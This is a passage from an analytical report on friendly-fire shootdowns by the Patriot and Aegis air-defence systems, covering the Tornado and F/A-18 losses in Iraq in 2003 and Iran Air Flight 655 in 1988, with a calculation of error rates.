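The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. The Army calls this autonomous battery operation, and it meant the crew could not see the wider airspace picture that other units shared.

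The isolation may also have deprived the crew of a second way to identify the Tornado. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted Mode 1 code, but the battery's equipment had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The Board suspected that the missing voice and data links had made the codes harder to obtain. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT master's thesis on the Tornado loss, points out that this left the crew with only Mode 4 to identify aircraft. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout the engagement, but the Tornado's transponder did not answer it.

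Loading the Mode 1 codes would have helped only if Mode 1 still worked on the aircraft. If the whole transponder had lost power, it could not have replied in any mode. A data link could have helped in either case, because other units might have known that a pair of Tornados was returning along that route. The Board considered it likely that a better picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise ZG710 as friendly without a working IFF. The missing data link therefore seems more important than the missing codes.

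Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because, once the aircraft began to descend, its flight met the programmed criteria. Engineers had based those criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, which made them very broad. Criteria broad enough to cover many missile designs also cover more of the ways an ordinary aircraft flies. The Board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter", based on the known threat from Iraq.

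The computer used the lack of an IFF response as one of the characteristics for recognising a hostile missile. The Tornado's lack of a response therefore helped to produce the missile label, and then appeared to confirm it when the crew interrogated the track, although this check gave them little new information.

Classifying the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile also brought it under the self-defence rules. The crew complied with every rule that applied, but the Board concluded that the self-defence rules were not robust enough to stop a crew from engaging a friendly aircraft misclassified in this way. Commanders had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and these rules gave them no reason to do otherwise.

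American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports a much narrower explanation from Central Command, whose investigators blamed the misidentification on the failure of the Tornado's transponder. They found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and no one was charged or disciplined. The British and American inquiries therefore agree that the crew followed the rules, but only the British one, as published, treats the rules and the classification criteria as causes.

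The Pentagon and the RAF Board may also disagree about the transponder. *Pentagon accused of cover up over downing of UK plane* (2004), an AFP report in Dawn, says the Pentagon found that an incorrect IFF setting was "in major part" to blame. That suggests someone handling the equipment made a mistake, whereas the RAF Board found a fault and cleared the navigator. Soldiers in Riggs's battalion had at first heard that the two dead airmen were responsible. The Board's account deserves more weight here because the Board had evidence that the navigator checked the switches.

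Accounts also differ on smaller details. Flight International (2004) called the Patriot operators newly trained, but the Ministry of Defence said they were fully trained and that their training had covered generic threats rather than Iraqi threats or false alarms. Riggs's Army sources told him that the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, while the Ministry of Defence and Hawley both say it appeared as an anti-radiation missile.

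### One minute or ten seconds

The RAF Board said that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Hawley (2007) put the time at less than ten seconds, but he gave that figure in a passage about how quickly crews must decide on ballistic missiles, and the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

Neither account specifies when its interval starts or ends, so the two figures could describe different intervals. The minute might run from the first appearance of the missile symbol to the expected impact, and the ten seconds from a later prompt to the last useful moment for a launch. That would reconcile the figures, but no published timeline of the crew's actions confirms it.

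The difference affects how much the crew could have done. The Board believed that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. If they had a minute, they could have watched the track for longer and perhaps called the neighbouring battery. A call through a relay would have been nearly useless in less than ten seconds, and the remaining chances to save the Tornado would have come earlier, when people set the classification criteria, planned the route and decided to operate a battery without its communications equipment.

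### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

A day after the Tornado loss, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003), which quotes the Washington Post, reports that the battery prepared to fire. The F-16 pilot fired a HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, which destroyed the radar's antenna but hurt nobody.

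The pilot's decision to shoot was understandable. A fighter's warning receiver can show that a radar is tracking the aircraft, but not whose radar it is. According to The Register (2004), the pilot assumed that this one was Iraqi. A friendly battery that had misidentified him would have been just as dangerous.

Riggs was nearby when the HARM struck. He recalled a flash of white light and said that the people around him thought Iraqi mortars were hitting them. An American pilot had fired the missile at an American battery, just after a battery had destroyed a British aircraft that it mistook for an anti-radiation missile. The pilot and the crew of the battery he fired on had no quick way to ask each other who they were. The Army's lessons-learned briefing later called for better ways for air-defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft.

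The Patriot crew's actions are less clear. Government Executive reported that they had left the system operating automatically so that they could take cover, and that the system had wrongly identified the aircraft as a foe. If so, nobody was at the console to stop it from firing. But the battery had not fired by the time the HARM hit, and no public account explains why. The published reports establish that the radar locked on and that the pilot destroyed it, but not how close the battery came to launching.

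### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado loss, according to Hawley, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic engagement mode. The computer could still select a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes the commanders wanted a chance to take a second look before the system fired.

The effect of making a launcher ready depended on the engagement mode:

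| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | The system waits for an operator to authorise each shot |
| Automatic | No launch | The system fires at a track that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it |

In semi-automatic mode, an officer could ready the launchers as a precaution and decide about the target later, but in automatic mode, with a qualifying track already on the screen, readying them removed the only thing preventing a launch. The commanders were using a control meant for preparing equipment to control firing, though its name still suggested preparation.

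The restriction also did not change who had the authority to fire. Riggs saw no change in the rules of engagement while he was with the battalion, despite the false missile tracks on its screens. The Patriots were on "weapons free", which he describes as permission for a battalion to launch without approval from higher command.

### Lieutenant White's F/A-18

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was one of two Navy F/A-18 pilots flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission over central Iraq. Patriot missiles destroyed his aircraft near Karbala and killed him. Central Command first said the aircraft was lost at about 11.30 p.m. (AFP, *Patriot missile may have downed missing warplane*, 2003), but Riggs gives a time just after midnight. Searchers found White's body in a lake ten days later.

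The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the sequence of events that Central Command released after more than 20 months. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified its air defence headquarters, the Information Coordination Center. Staff there designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the fighting, also detected a missile and decided that it was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The operators at all three places then became "increasingly confident" that they were watching the same hostile missile.

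The agreement between the two batteries and the coordination centre was weaker evidence than it must have seemed. The batteries used the same kind of system, so the same flaw could mislead both, and the coordination centre was judging a track that a battery had already reported as a missile. A third opinion would have added much more if it had come from a different kind of sensor, or from someone who knew where the Navy's aircraft were.

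The crews also had reasons to expect a missile there. Riggs had attended intelligence briefings that predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads in the Karbala Gap, a narrow approach on the road to Baghdad. He had left Echo Battery, the battery that fired, before the shootdown, and his account of that night relies on unnamed sources. They told him that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq for the supposed missile and a predicted impact point on Echo's own position, and that the track looked more convincing than any false missile track the soldiers had seen.

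The accounts diverge on what the officers ordered and what the system did next.

| Point | Central Command, as reported by The Washington Post | Hawley | Riggs's sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was on the screens | The F/A-18, mistaken for a missile | A false missile track caused by radar interference | The F/A-18, shown as a ballistic missile |
| Order from the coordination centre | Launch two missiles | "Bring your launchers to ready" | Bring the launchers up to "operate" |
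| How the launch began | On the centre's order | Automatically, from the first available launcher | Automatically, with two missiles |

Hawley says that the tactical director at the battalion's command post intended his order only to make the launchers ready. The batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the system fired when a launcher became ready. Riggs reported much the same sequence in 2004, citing sources who said the order "cocked the gun" for an automated launch.

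Hawley and Riggs agree that an order to make the launchers ready let the system fire automatically. Their agreement is good evidence but not proof, because one account relies on unnamed sources and the other on an investigation whose reports are classified. Central Command's version may be consistent with theirs. Hawley himself calls the order "tantamount to an order to engage", and Central Command might have described it by its effect in a short public summary. But that wording obscures whether the officer misjudged the target and ordered a launch, or meant only to prepare the launchers and misunderstood what the system would do.

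Riggs explains that an operator could have pressed a tab for more data on the track, which would have shown whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. According to his sources, the missiles launched before anyone could look. The screens then indicated that the crew had destroyed a ballistic missile, and the soldiers celebrated.

About 100 miles further south, another Patriot crew, Alpha Battery, saw the second F/A-18's track change from unknown to ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say that Alpha's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data. They had more time because they were further from the supposed impact point. They held fire, and the pilot survived. If the account is accurate, the information needed to recognise the error was available that night, and the extra time allowed the crew to use it.

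### Broken procedures and the withdrawal of authority

Central Command's investigators found that soldiers had violated standard procedures for launching the missiles, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Central Command did not identify the procedures in its public summary, so the violation might have concerned the order to the launchers, the failure to check the track, or something else.

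According to Hawley, the Army's board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. The board thought he had enough evidence by then to do so. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning hindsight, because the director and his crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". Both accounts can be true, since senior commanders do not have to accept a board's recommendation. General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings before their release, but the spokeswoman did not know the review's outcome.

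The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then withdrew their authority to engage, even in self-defence. Crews now needed permission from the Air Force controlling authority for each shot. Hawley concludes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond. The Patriot crews did not fire again during the campaign, and the Iraqis launched no more ballistic missiles.

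The restriction may not have reached every battery immediately. Riggs's sources say that the day after White's death, Echo Battery's radar displayed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, when the crew had lost contact with the coordination centre. They believed they had authority to fire in that situation, but their commanders did not trust the system and did not fire. The sources thought the tracks were friendly aircraft.

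According to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working, and soldiers had often complained that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce. The investigators of the F/A-18 shootdown therefore had no battalion recordings to check against the operators' memories.

### False missile tracks before and during the invasion

The Washington Post noted that Central Command did not explain how operators had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile. Broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles plausibly explain the Tornado shootdown, since a descending jet can resemble a missile diving towards a radar. A ballistic missile is harder to confuse with an aircraft because it climbs far higher and, according to Riggs, the Iraqi ones flew at up to three times the speed of sound.

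Before the invasion, Patriot crews were already seeing tracks of ballistic missiles that did not exist. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) cites Riggs's reporting that such tracks appeared hundreds of times, and that soldiers had only malfunctioning mobile phones to check with other batteries whether a target was real. Some tracks corresponded to nothing in the sky, and others to friendly aircraft. At Camp Virginia in Kuwait, Riggs watched soldiers track an apparent Iraqi missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

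The battalion's commanders knew about the problem but could not get an explanation. One officer wrote daily reports on it, which he said went to higher command. Lieutenant Colonel Joe Fischetti, the battalion commander, demanded an answer from a Raytheon representative in front of Riggs. The company's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so the soldiers could not practise recognising them.

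A Patriot battery in Jordan had encountered false missile tracks before the war. Riggs quoted an internal Army report that someone had posted online by mistake. According to the report, nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about these tracks, and sharing the experience across the region could have minimised the problem. White's father told Riggs that the pilots had not been warned about the false tracks either. The only warning his son had mentioned was the news that a Patriot had shot down the Tornado.

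### Postol's hypothesis of overlapping radars

Theodore Postol, a professor of science and security policy at MIT, proposed that Patriot radars were creating false targets for one another. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, he considers two similar radars tracking the same aircraft in the same operating mode.

A radar calculates distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. Suppose that a second radar's pulse also bounces off the aircraft and reaches the first radar slightly later than the first radar's own echo. If the first radar treats the late pulse as one of its own, it calculates that there is a second object further away in the same direction. The extra distance is

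(c × dt + dR) / 2

where c is the speed of light, dt is the difference in timing between the two pulses, and dR is the difference in the lengths of their paths. The radar divides by two because it assumes that the pulse has travelled out and back. In Postol's example, the second pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds late. Light covers 30 kilometres in that time, so the false target appears 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft.

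The false target also appears higher, because the radar is looking upwards. If an aircraft is 30 kilometres from the radar and 9 kilometres above the ground, a false target 15 kilometres further along the same line would appear 45 kilometres away and, ignoring the curve of the Earth, 13.5 kilometres up. It would also seem faster. At these distances, an aircraft crossing the radar's view at 250 metres per second would produce a false target crossing at 375 metres per second.

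That is still far too slow for a ballistic missile, so distance alone cannot explain the error. The timing of the pulses could account for the remaining speed. If the gap between the pulses changed by seven millionths of a second every second, the false target would appear to approach or recede about one kilometre per second faster than the aircraft. Postol argued that, for certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, the false target's apparent height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a ballistic missile.

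There were many radars in the area. McCarthy, drawing on the Defense Science Board's review, counts 40 American and 22 allied Patriot units in the theatre. Postol estimated the positions of some from a slide in an Army briefing and mapped where their coverage overlapped. But he had no recordings of the radar signals, and his title fairly describes the result as an informed guess.

The hypothesis also explains how a missile fired at a false target could hit a real aircraft. The false target lies in the same direction as the aircraft that produced it, and according to MIT Technology Review, Patriot might then have correlated the two. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 case, there was no ballistic missile, and the PAC-3's own seeker found White's aircraft instead.

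### How well the hypothesis fits each shootdown

Sources other than Postol give some support to interference as a cause of the F/A-18 shootdown. Hawley wrote in 2017 that investigators had later attributed the false ballistic-missile track to electromagnetic interference from radars. In 2007 he had described the event as a misclassification of the F/A-18, which is closer to Central Command's version, and he did not explain the change. According to a report summarised by the Arms Control Association, interfering electronic signals could have contributed to the mistaken interception of an American fighter. Neither source confirms the specific mechanism Postol proposed.

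The reports from two batteries are hard to reconcile with his simplest version. Each radar would show a false target beyond the aircraft along its own line of sight, so two radars in different places would tend to show false targets in different places. Yet the operators believed they were all tracking one missile. John Pike, director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, told Riggs that every radar was reporting a separate track and that this could confuse the computers. The network might have merged several false tracks into one, but without recordings nobody outside the inquiry can check.

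The Tornado shootdown is more disputed. In September 2004, Dawn reported that Postol rejected every claim the Pentagon had made about it. From data in an appendix to the American report, he concluded that the missile track was false, probably caused by interference from nearby Patriots. By his reading, the track appeared to be heading for a troop camp 15 kilometres north of the battery. The computer had put it in Category 9, a threat level too low for it to mark the track for engagement, whereas a missile aimed at the battery would have been in Category 1. The crew fired anyway, and the Patriot missile homed in on the Tornado because it was the only object there.

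The RAF Board's account conflicts with Postol's on basic facts. The Board found that the track was heading directly towards the battery and that ZG710's own descent matched the classification. It also concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. If Postol is right, a working transponder might not have saved the aircraft, because its reply would have come from a different distance than the false target's. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles might not have helped either, unless they excluded the false track.

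The Board's explanation is simpler, because a real aircraft was descending in a way that met the criteria. Postol's strongest points are the track's direction and threat category, and the Ministry of Defence's summary contains no track data that could answer them. His slides showed how an aircraft could produce a false ballistic missile target, but this crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile. In both accounts, the battery lacked its data link. Postol thought that a working link would have revealed both the false target and the friendly aircraft.

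The American authorities did not adopt his hypothesis in their public findings. Central Command attributed the Tornado loss to the transponder and left the F/A-18 track unexplained. When Riggs asked about the false tracks in early 2004, Raytheon referred him to the Army, whose spokesmen would not comment until the investigations were over. In December 2004 the U.S. Army declared the system successful at its mission of stopping ballistic missiles in *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004).

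## Finding out which conditions the designers assumed

The Army's claim that Patriot had done its job against ballistic missiles was fair. A Defense Science Board task force reported that nine Iraqi missiles threatened areas Patriot was defending, and that the batteries engaged all nine, with eight clear successes and one probable one. But the task force also found that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software seemed to be a "poor match" to the conditions of the war.

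Crews ran Patriot largely on automatic and had learned to trust its software. The task force thought crews would need this approach in a heavy missile attack. In the 30 days of the war, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile that Patriot engaged.

To judge whether a weapon suits the conditions it is used in, an investigator has to know which conditions its designers and commanders assumed. They rarely list these assumptions, but they leave evidence of them in requirements, software criteria, training exercises and orders.

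### Reading assumptions out of rules, exercises and orders

One way to find an assumption the designers made is to take a single rule or exercise and ask what the traffic would have to be like for it to work. For example, Patriot's software treated the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. That rule works only if nearly all friendly aircraft have transponders that answer. The investigator can then compare that condition with the traffic the crew met.

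For Aegis, the stated purpose is a good place to start. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Fogarty based his opinion that the Navy had designed its identification tools for the open ocean on the fact that naval weapons could reach further, and often react faster, than sensors could evaluate a target. Far out at sea, distance makes up for this. An aircraft detected 150 miles from a ship and flying at 383 knots, Flight 655's final speed, needs about 22 minutes to come within ten miles. Flight 655 was shot down about seven minutes after takeoff. Crowe made a similar point when he wrote that the long-range radar gave operators time to gather data and make considered judgements. The design therefore relied on aircraft being far enough away for the crew to make those judgements.

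Both men were writing after the disaster, and Fogarty was describing the Navy's tools in general. A requirements document from when the Navy ordered Aegis would be better evidence of what the designers intended. The investigation's list of more than 300 exhibits includes slides about the combat system, but no title that looks like a requirements document. "Designed for the open ocean" is therefore a well-placed admiral's judgement, which the investigation did not trace back to the designers.

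The settings in the ship's computers are more direct evidence, at least of what the ship's officers expected. One rule automatically labelled unknown tracks "assumed enemy" if they were at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Whoever wrote the rule was thinking of supersonic attackers. That minimum speed is three times the highest speed Flight 655 reached, so the rule could not have marked the airliner as an enemy. The operators and the task group's order about tracks from Iran determined how slower, lower aircraft were labelled.

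Exercises can also show which conditions were assumed. On 9 May 1988, in the Philippines, the Vincennes crew practised against 17 attacking American aircraft. They had to distinguish these from other military aircraft and from the normal traffic around Clark Air Base, so the exercise included bystanders. But the crew relied mainly on Mode 4 to tell friends from enemies, a test that any airliner would fail. Fogarty later recommended that live-missile exercises include drones flying like airliners, with civil IFF codes, close to simulated attackers, which suggests that the fleet was not already training that way.

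Orders can contain assumptions that conflict. In September 1986 the commander of American naval forces in the region amended his orders to warn that the most serious threat was a suicide attack, probably by a craft that would seem to behave normally until it struck. In its 1988 briefing for arriving ships, however, the task force advised crews to be concerned about aircraft that deviated from the normal pattern. A crew that followed both would suspect an airliner that was late or off its usual route, and could not fully trust one that was on time and in the right place.

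### What Patriot's designers had in mind

The Army first built Patriot to defend against aircraft, and according to Hawley it has used the system mainly against ballistic missiles only since the 1991 Gulf War. The designers assumed heavy raids when they built the automatic mode, whose logic reportedly came from Safeguard. As with Aegis, the evidence for this comes from later accounts of the designers' intentions, not from the programme's own papers.

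By 2003 Patriot officially no longer had a role against aircraft. The Defense Science Board notes that it had no assigned air-defence role in Iraq. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. Crews were not supposed to target aircraft, so a battery was likely to shoot one down only if the crew or the computer misclassified it as a missile. Nearly all the protection for friendly aircraft therefore depended on correct classification.

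The broad classification criteria for anti-radiation missiles contained the assumption that few aircraft would descend towards a battery and risk being mistaken for missiles. But batteries in Kuwait were near the routes that aircraft used to return to base.

The task force also found that people throughout American air defence tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis and AWACS aircraft routinely exchanged data and matched one another's tracks. But it concluded that the communication links, the means of matching tracks and the overall design for sharing information were "simply not there".

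The table lists the main assumptions for both systems. Some entries in the last column are inferences, because the inquiries did not always investigate who knew what.

| System | What people assumed | What the crews met | Who knew of the gap beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | A ship detects aircraft far away and has time to identify them | An airfield 47 miles away, and about seven minutes between detection and launch | Commanders and crew knew where the airfield was; the investigation names nobody who had worked out the lost time |
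| Aegis | Any track that starts in Iran should count as an assumed enemy | A joint civil and military airfield, with ten civil flights on that day's schedule | The task force staff and the crew, who had a timetable |
| Aegis | Harmless aircraft can identify themselves | An airliner with no Mode 4 that did not answer the radio | The task force staff, who told arriving crews that airliners would not answer on the military frequency |
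| Aegis | The captain does not need altitude on the large screens | A climbing airliner that the captain believed was diving | The investigation names nobody |
| Aegis | An IFF reply comes from the aircraft the operator has selected | A reply that probably came from the airfield | Designers knew that operators had to move the range gate by hand; nobody seems to have foreseen the effect of ducting |
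| Patriot | Missiles will arrive in large numbers | Nine missiles and some 41,000 friendly sorties | Coalition planners must have expected heavy air traffic |
| Patriot | Friendly aircraft answer Mode 4 | Frequent Mode 4 failures | Participants in many earlier exercises |
| Patriot | The software does not confuse aircraft with missiles | A Tornado shown as an anti-radiation missile and an F/A-18 as a ballistic missile | Testers and developers |
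| Patriot | Operators will catch the software's mistakes | Crews whom the Army had trained to trust the software | Nobody had tested the assumption |
| Patriot | Tracks from other units reach the battery | Weak links, and none for data at the battery that shot down the Tornado | The battery's crew and its headquarters |
| Patriot | A missile track means that there is a missile | Tracks of missiles that did not exist | A battery in Jordan, commanders in Kuwait and the manufacturer |

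### Which conditions were really unanticipated

Few of these conditions can fairly be called unanticipated, and the best candidates are unusual combinations of events. Engineers understood ducting and knew that the range gate stayed where the operator left it, but there is no sign that anyone had predicted their combined effect beside a military airfield. Similarly, nobody responsible for the Tornado seems to have known that its IFF could lose power without a cockpit warning.

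The Mode 4 failures, by contrast, did not surprise the Defense Science Board, which said the system had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting repair. It did not record what Patriot crews had heard about the problem. A crew who knew that friendly transponders often failed would have had good reason to treat a missing reply as weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile, even without knowing which aircraft had the fault.

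Testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles, which is the clearest case of knowledge that never reached the crews. According to Hawley, software upgrades did not fully correct the problem. Developers kept looking for technical fixes and assumed that operators would compensate in the meantime. Hawley leaves open whether the Army's users were never told, or heard about the problem and did little. Either way, they continued to believe that the system would not make this error.

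His account of a later Patriot test suggests one reason why such findings get lost. When a test reveals a hardware or software fault, the programme manager has to produce a plan for correcting it before the Army releases the equipment. But when the Army's independent evaluator told the commands responsible for training about a weakness, they did not have to reply. If the same arrangement applied before 2003, there could easily have been nobody obliged to act on a misclassification problem that everyone had agreed to treat as a matter for operators.

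The Vincennes shootdown should have been a warning to the Patriot programme. Hawley thought the two systems operated similarly in many respects, and specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had widely discussed the 1988 shootdown. Yet when his team reviewed some 20 years of the Army's human-factors assessments of Patriot, they found no mention of it.

In the Gulf, American authorities had recognised the danger to airliners well before July 1988. Their September 1987 notice about the distress frequency also warned that aircraft could be at risk if they failed to identify themselves. The near miss involving British Airways Flight 147 on 8 June 1988 was a more specific warning. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, it was the first documented conflict between a civil aircraft and a ship of the task force. Air traffic controllers in Dubai protested formally,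 so officials knew about it before the Vincennes fired. The incident showed that warships and civil traffic were using the same airspace without adequate coordination, although the investigation does not record that the crew of the ship, the Halyburton, mistook the airliner for an attacker and prepared to shoot it down.

The task force first sent airline schedules to its ships on 28 June, five days before the shootdown. The investigators did not say whether the near miss had prompted this. The message gave the days and departure time of Flight 655, which were of little use once the flight had left late.

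The Aegis Training Center may also have warned the Vincennes when it briefed the ship on 11 May at Subic Bay in the Philippines. The briefing covered lessons other crews had learned from operating the Aegis radar in the Strait of Hormuz and the Gulf. The investigation does not describe the briefing's contents in any more detail, so it is not evidence that the crew was warned about ducting or airliners and ignored the advice.

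The ship also left for the Gulf at short notice and missed two exercises that were normally part of the preparation. Nothing in the investigation suggests that those exercises included airliners. The task force's air operations officers did not specifically discuss commercial routes when they briefed the ship's helicopter crews on 22 May. However, Rogers and the task force commander talked several times before July about the complexity of the civil traffic.

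The Patriot crews lacked knowledge that testers, developers and another battery already had, so sharing test results more widely might have helped them. The Vincennes crew knew that airliners used Bandar Abbas and that many would not answer a warning, but nobody had given them a reliable way to recognise an airliner in the few minutes available. Another message about civil traffic would probably have changed little.

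### What USS Sides saw

If conditions in the Gulf made the mistake likely, other ships in the same waters should have been prone to it too. The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles east of the Vincennes, was also tracking the airliner, and their captain decided it was no threat.

The tactical action officer on Sides, who directed the ship's weapons, ordered a fire-control radar to lock on to the airliner soon after take-off, and the crew reported over the data link that the ship's weapons were on target. The crew's memories were also inconsistent. The tactical action officer recalled the aircraft at about 10,000 feet as it left Bandar Abbas, while another crew member recalled 3,500 feet. Sides was therefore not simply calmer or better informed than Vincennes.

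Even so, at least one operator, who saw the aircraft at 7,000 feet with a Mode 3 code beginning with 67, correctly judged it to be a "Haj" flight, the crews' nickname for the regular service from Bandar Abbas. A colleague remembered that the two of them had told the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. An observer in the room described growing excitement and people yelling about a commercial aircraft. Someone on each ship recognised that the track might be an airliner, but the suggestion did not settle the identification on either ship.

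The captain of Sides had other reasons for holding fire. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and considered how close the aircraft would come to his ship, an F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar signals from the aircraft, and precedent. He then turned to an Iranian patrol aircraft further west. His reference to the F-14 implies that he could decide against shooting without rejecting that label.

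Rogers could have used some of this reasoning, since he also knew that the aircraft was sending no radar signals. But the airliner was flying past Sides, while it appeared to be coming straight at the Vincennes. Unlike Sides, the Vincennes was also manoeuvring through a gunfight with a jammed gun. The comparison is good evidence that a crew in the Gulf could interpret the aircraft correctly, or at least safely, with less advanced equipment than Aegis, but weaker evidence that the captain of Sides would have held fire in Rogers's position.

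### Crew, captain, rules, transponder and display

Crew error, above all the false reports of descent, is the strongest rival explanation for the loss of Flight 655. General Crist also criticised how the ship had arranged its team. Before reaching the Gulf, Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, and an inexperienced officer had taken over as coordinator. Crist thought this had removed a second check on the operators' reports, although he did not think Rogers could have foreseen it.

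These errors would have been dangerous anywhere, but far from land the crew would have had more time to notice them. The case for crew error is weaker for Patriot. Hawley warns against putting too much blame on operators who did what the Army had taught them. He traces their mistakes to decisions that developers, engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

Others blame the captain. Commander David Carlson, who commanded Sides, later publicly criticised Rogers as too aggressive. The evidence in the official investigation is mixed. Rogers took his ship towards the gunboats at high speed and into Iranian waters. When he asked for permission to fire on them, the task force commander first told him to check that they were not leaving. But Rogers's superiors had sent him north to investigate the boats, and they approved his request within about two minutes. He also held fire on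 the aircraft when it reached 20 miles, although he already had permission to shoot.

If Carlson was right about Rogers, that would help explain why the Vincennes was fighting so close to an Iranian airfield, but not the false altitude reports. It is also compatible with the operating-conditions explanation, because a captain's decisions can put a ship in conditions that its equipment and crew handle badly.

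The rules of engagement do not fully explain the shootdowns either. The USS Sides and the other American ships in the task force worked under the same rules as the Vincennes but did not shoot down an airliner. In Iraq, the self-defence rules made a misclassification lethal, but they did not cause the error.

A broken transponder cannot explain all three shootdowns, though it may have been essential to the loss of the Tornado. Flight 655 had a working transponder, and accounts of the F/A-18 loss describe a mistaken or false missile track. A system that depends on transponders has to cope when some of them fail, and after so many failures in exercises, another in wartime was predictable.

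The displays on the Vincennes clearly contributed. Crowe and Defense Secretary Carlucci visited a mock-up of the Aegis control room at Wallops Island, Virginia, for a partial reconstruction of the shootdown. Afterwards, Crowe thought a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest, and he recommended more work on the displays, including an indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The setting made this fault more serious. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs of harmless intent in the Gulf, because geography left so little time to assess an aircraft. A captain with 20 minutes could have asked for the altitude several times, but Rogers depended on what he heard in the last minute.

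The Sides comparison has a parallel with Patriot, since nearly all of the coalition's Patriot units went through the war without shooting down a friendly aircraft. The mismatch between assumed and wartime conditions therefore cannot have been enough to cause a shootdown by itself. Local circumstances also mattered, such as the Tornado battery's missing data link and the order that readied the launchers before the F/A-18 was hit.

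But the other batteries' clean records do not prove that they were safe, because a mismatch that makes a rare mistake more likely will still leave most crews with clean records. The soldiers at Camp Virginia believed they had come close to a shootdown of their own. The task force cautioned that the incidents involved complex chains of failures and that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

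### "Performed as designed"

Operating conditions explain the Patriot shootdowns better than the Vincennes shootdown. In both Patriot cases, the system reported a nonexistent missile, in traffic quite unlike a missile raid, to crews who had learned to trust it. On the Vincennes, the computers had the correct altitude and IFF code. The conditions left the crew short of time and of good ways to identify an airliner, but the worst of the false information came from people.

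This difference is the basis of the Navy's defence of Aegis. Crowe wrote that the system "performed as designed" and that its sensor data were accurate, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. He attributed the crew's lost time to operating close to an airfield, not to the system. The data tapes support him on the sensors, but a system can perform as designed and still be poorly suited to the place where commanders send it. His request for better displays is also hard to reconcile with a complete defence of the design.

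Crowe also defended the decision to send an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf. He considered Iran's Silkworm, a land-launched anti-ship missile, the most serious threat to shipping there. Iran had fired ten of them at Kuwait and built seven more launch sites around the Strait of Hormuz. A crew could launch one at a few minutes' notice, and it would reach its target in seconds. No other American ship was as capable of stopping it.

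That was a strong reason to send the Vincennes. But in his argument, Crowe weighed the ship's value only against the threat it was meant to counter. He did not address how its crew, with the same few minutes to react, would deal with the airliners that crossed the Strait every day.

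## Working out error rates for the traffic actually present

The risk that Crowe left out can be estimated. The more harmless aircraft there are near a weapon, the more chances its crew has to fire at one by mistake. The Patriot figures from 2003 illustrate the calculation.

The coalition flew 41,000 sorties and engaged nine missiles during the war, which the Defense Science Board described as "a 4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio". Nine of the eleven American engagements were correct, and Hawley gives the other two, or 18 per cent, as Patriot's fratricide rate. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, thought that rate unacceptable and asked Hawley's team to find out how the crews came to make such mistakes.

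The 18 per cent fratricide rate depends as much on how many missiles Iraq fired as on Patriot itself. If Iraq had fired ninety missiles and the crews had engaged them all while shooting down the same two aircraft, the rate would have been about 2 per cent with the same radar, software and training.

### One error rate in two wars

The calculation needs four quantities. M is the number of enemy missiles and h is the share of them that the crews engage. N is the number of friendly sorties, and f is the false-engagement rate, the chance that a crew or its computer fires on a friendly aircraft during any one sortie. The share of engagements that are correct is then

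hM / (hM + fN)

In 2003 M was 9, h was 1 and N was 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns put f at about one in 20,000, so fN is 2.05. The share of correct engagements is 9 divided by 11.05, or about 81 per cent.

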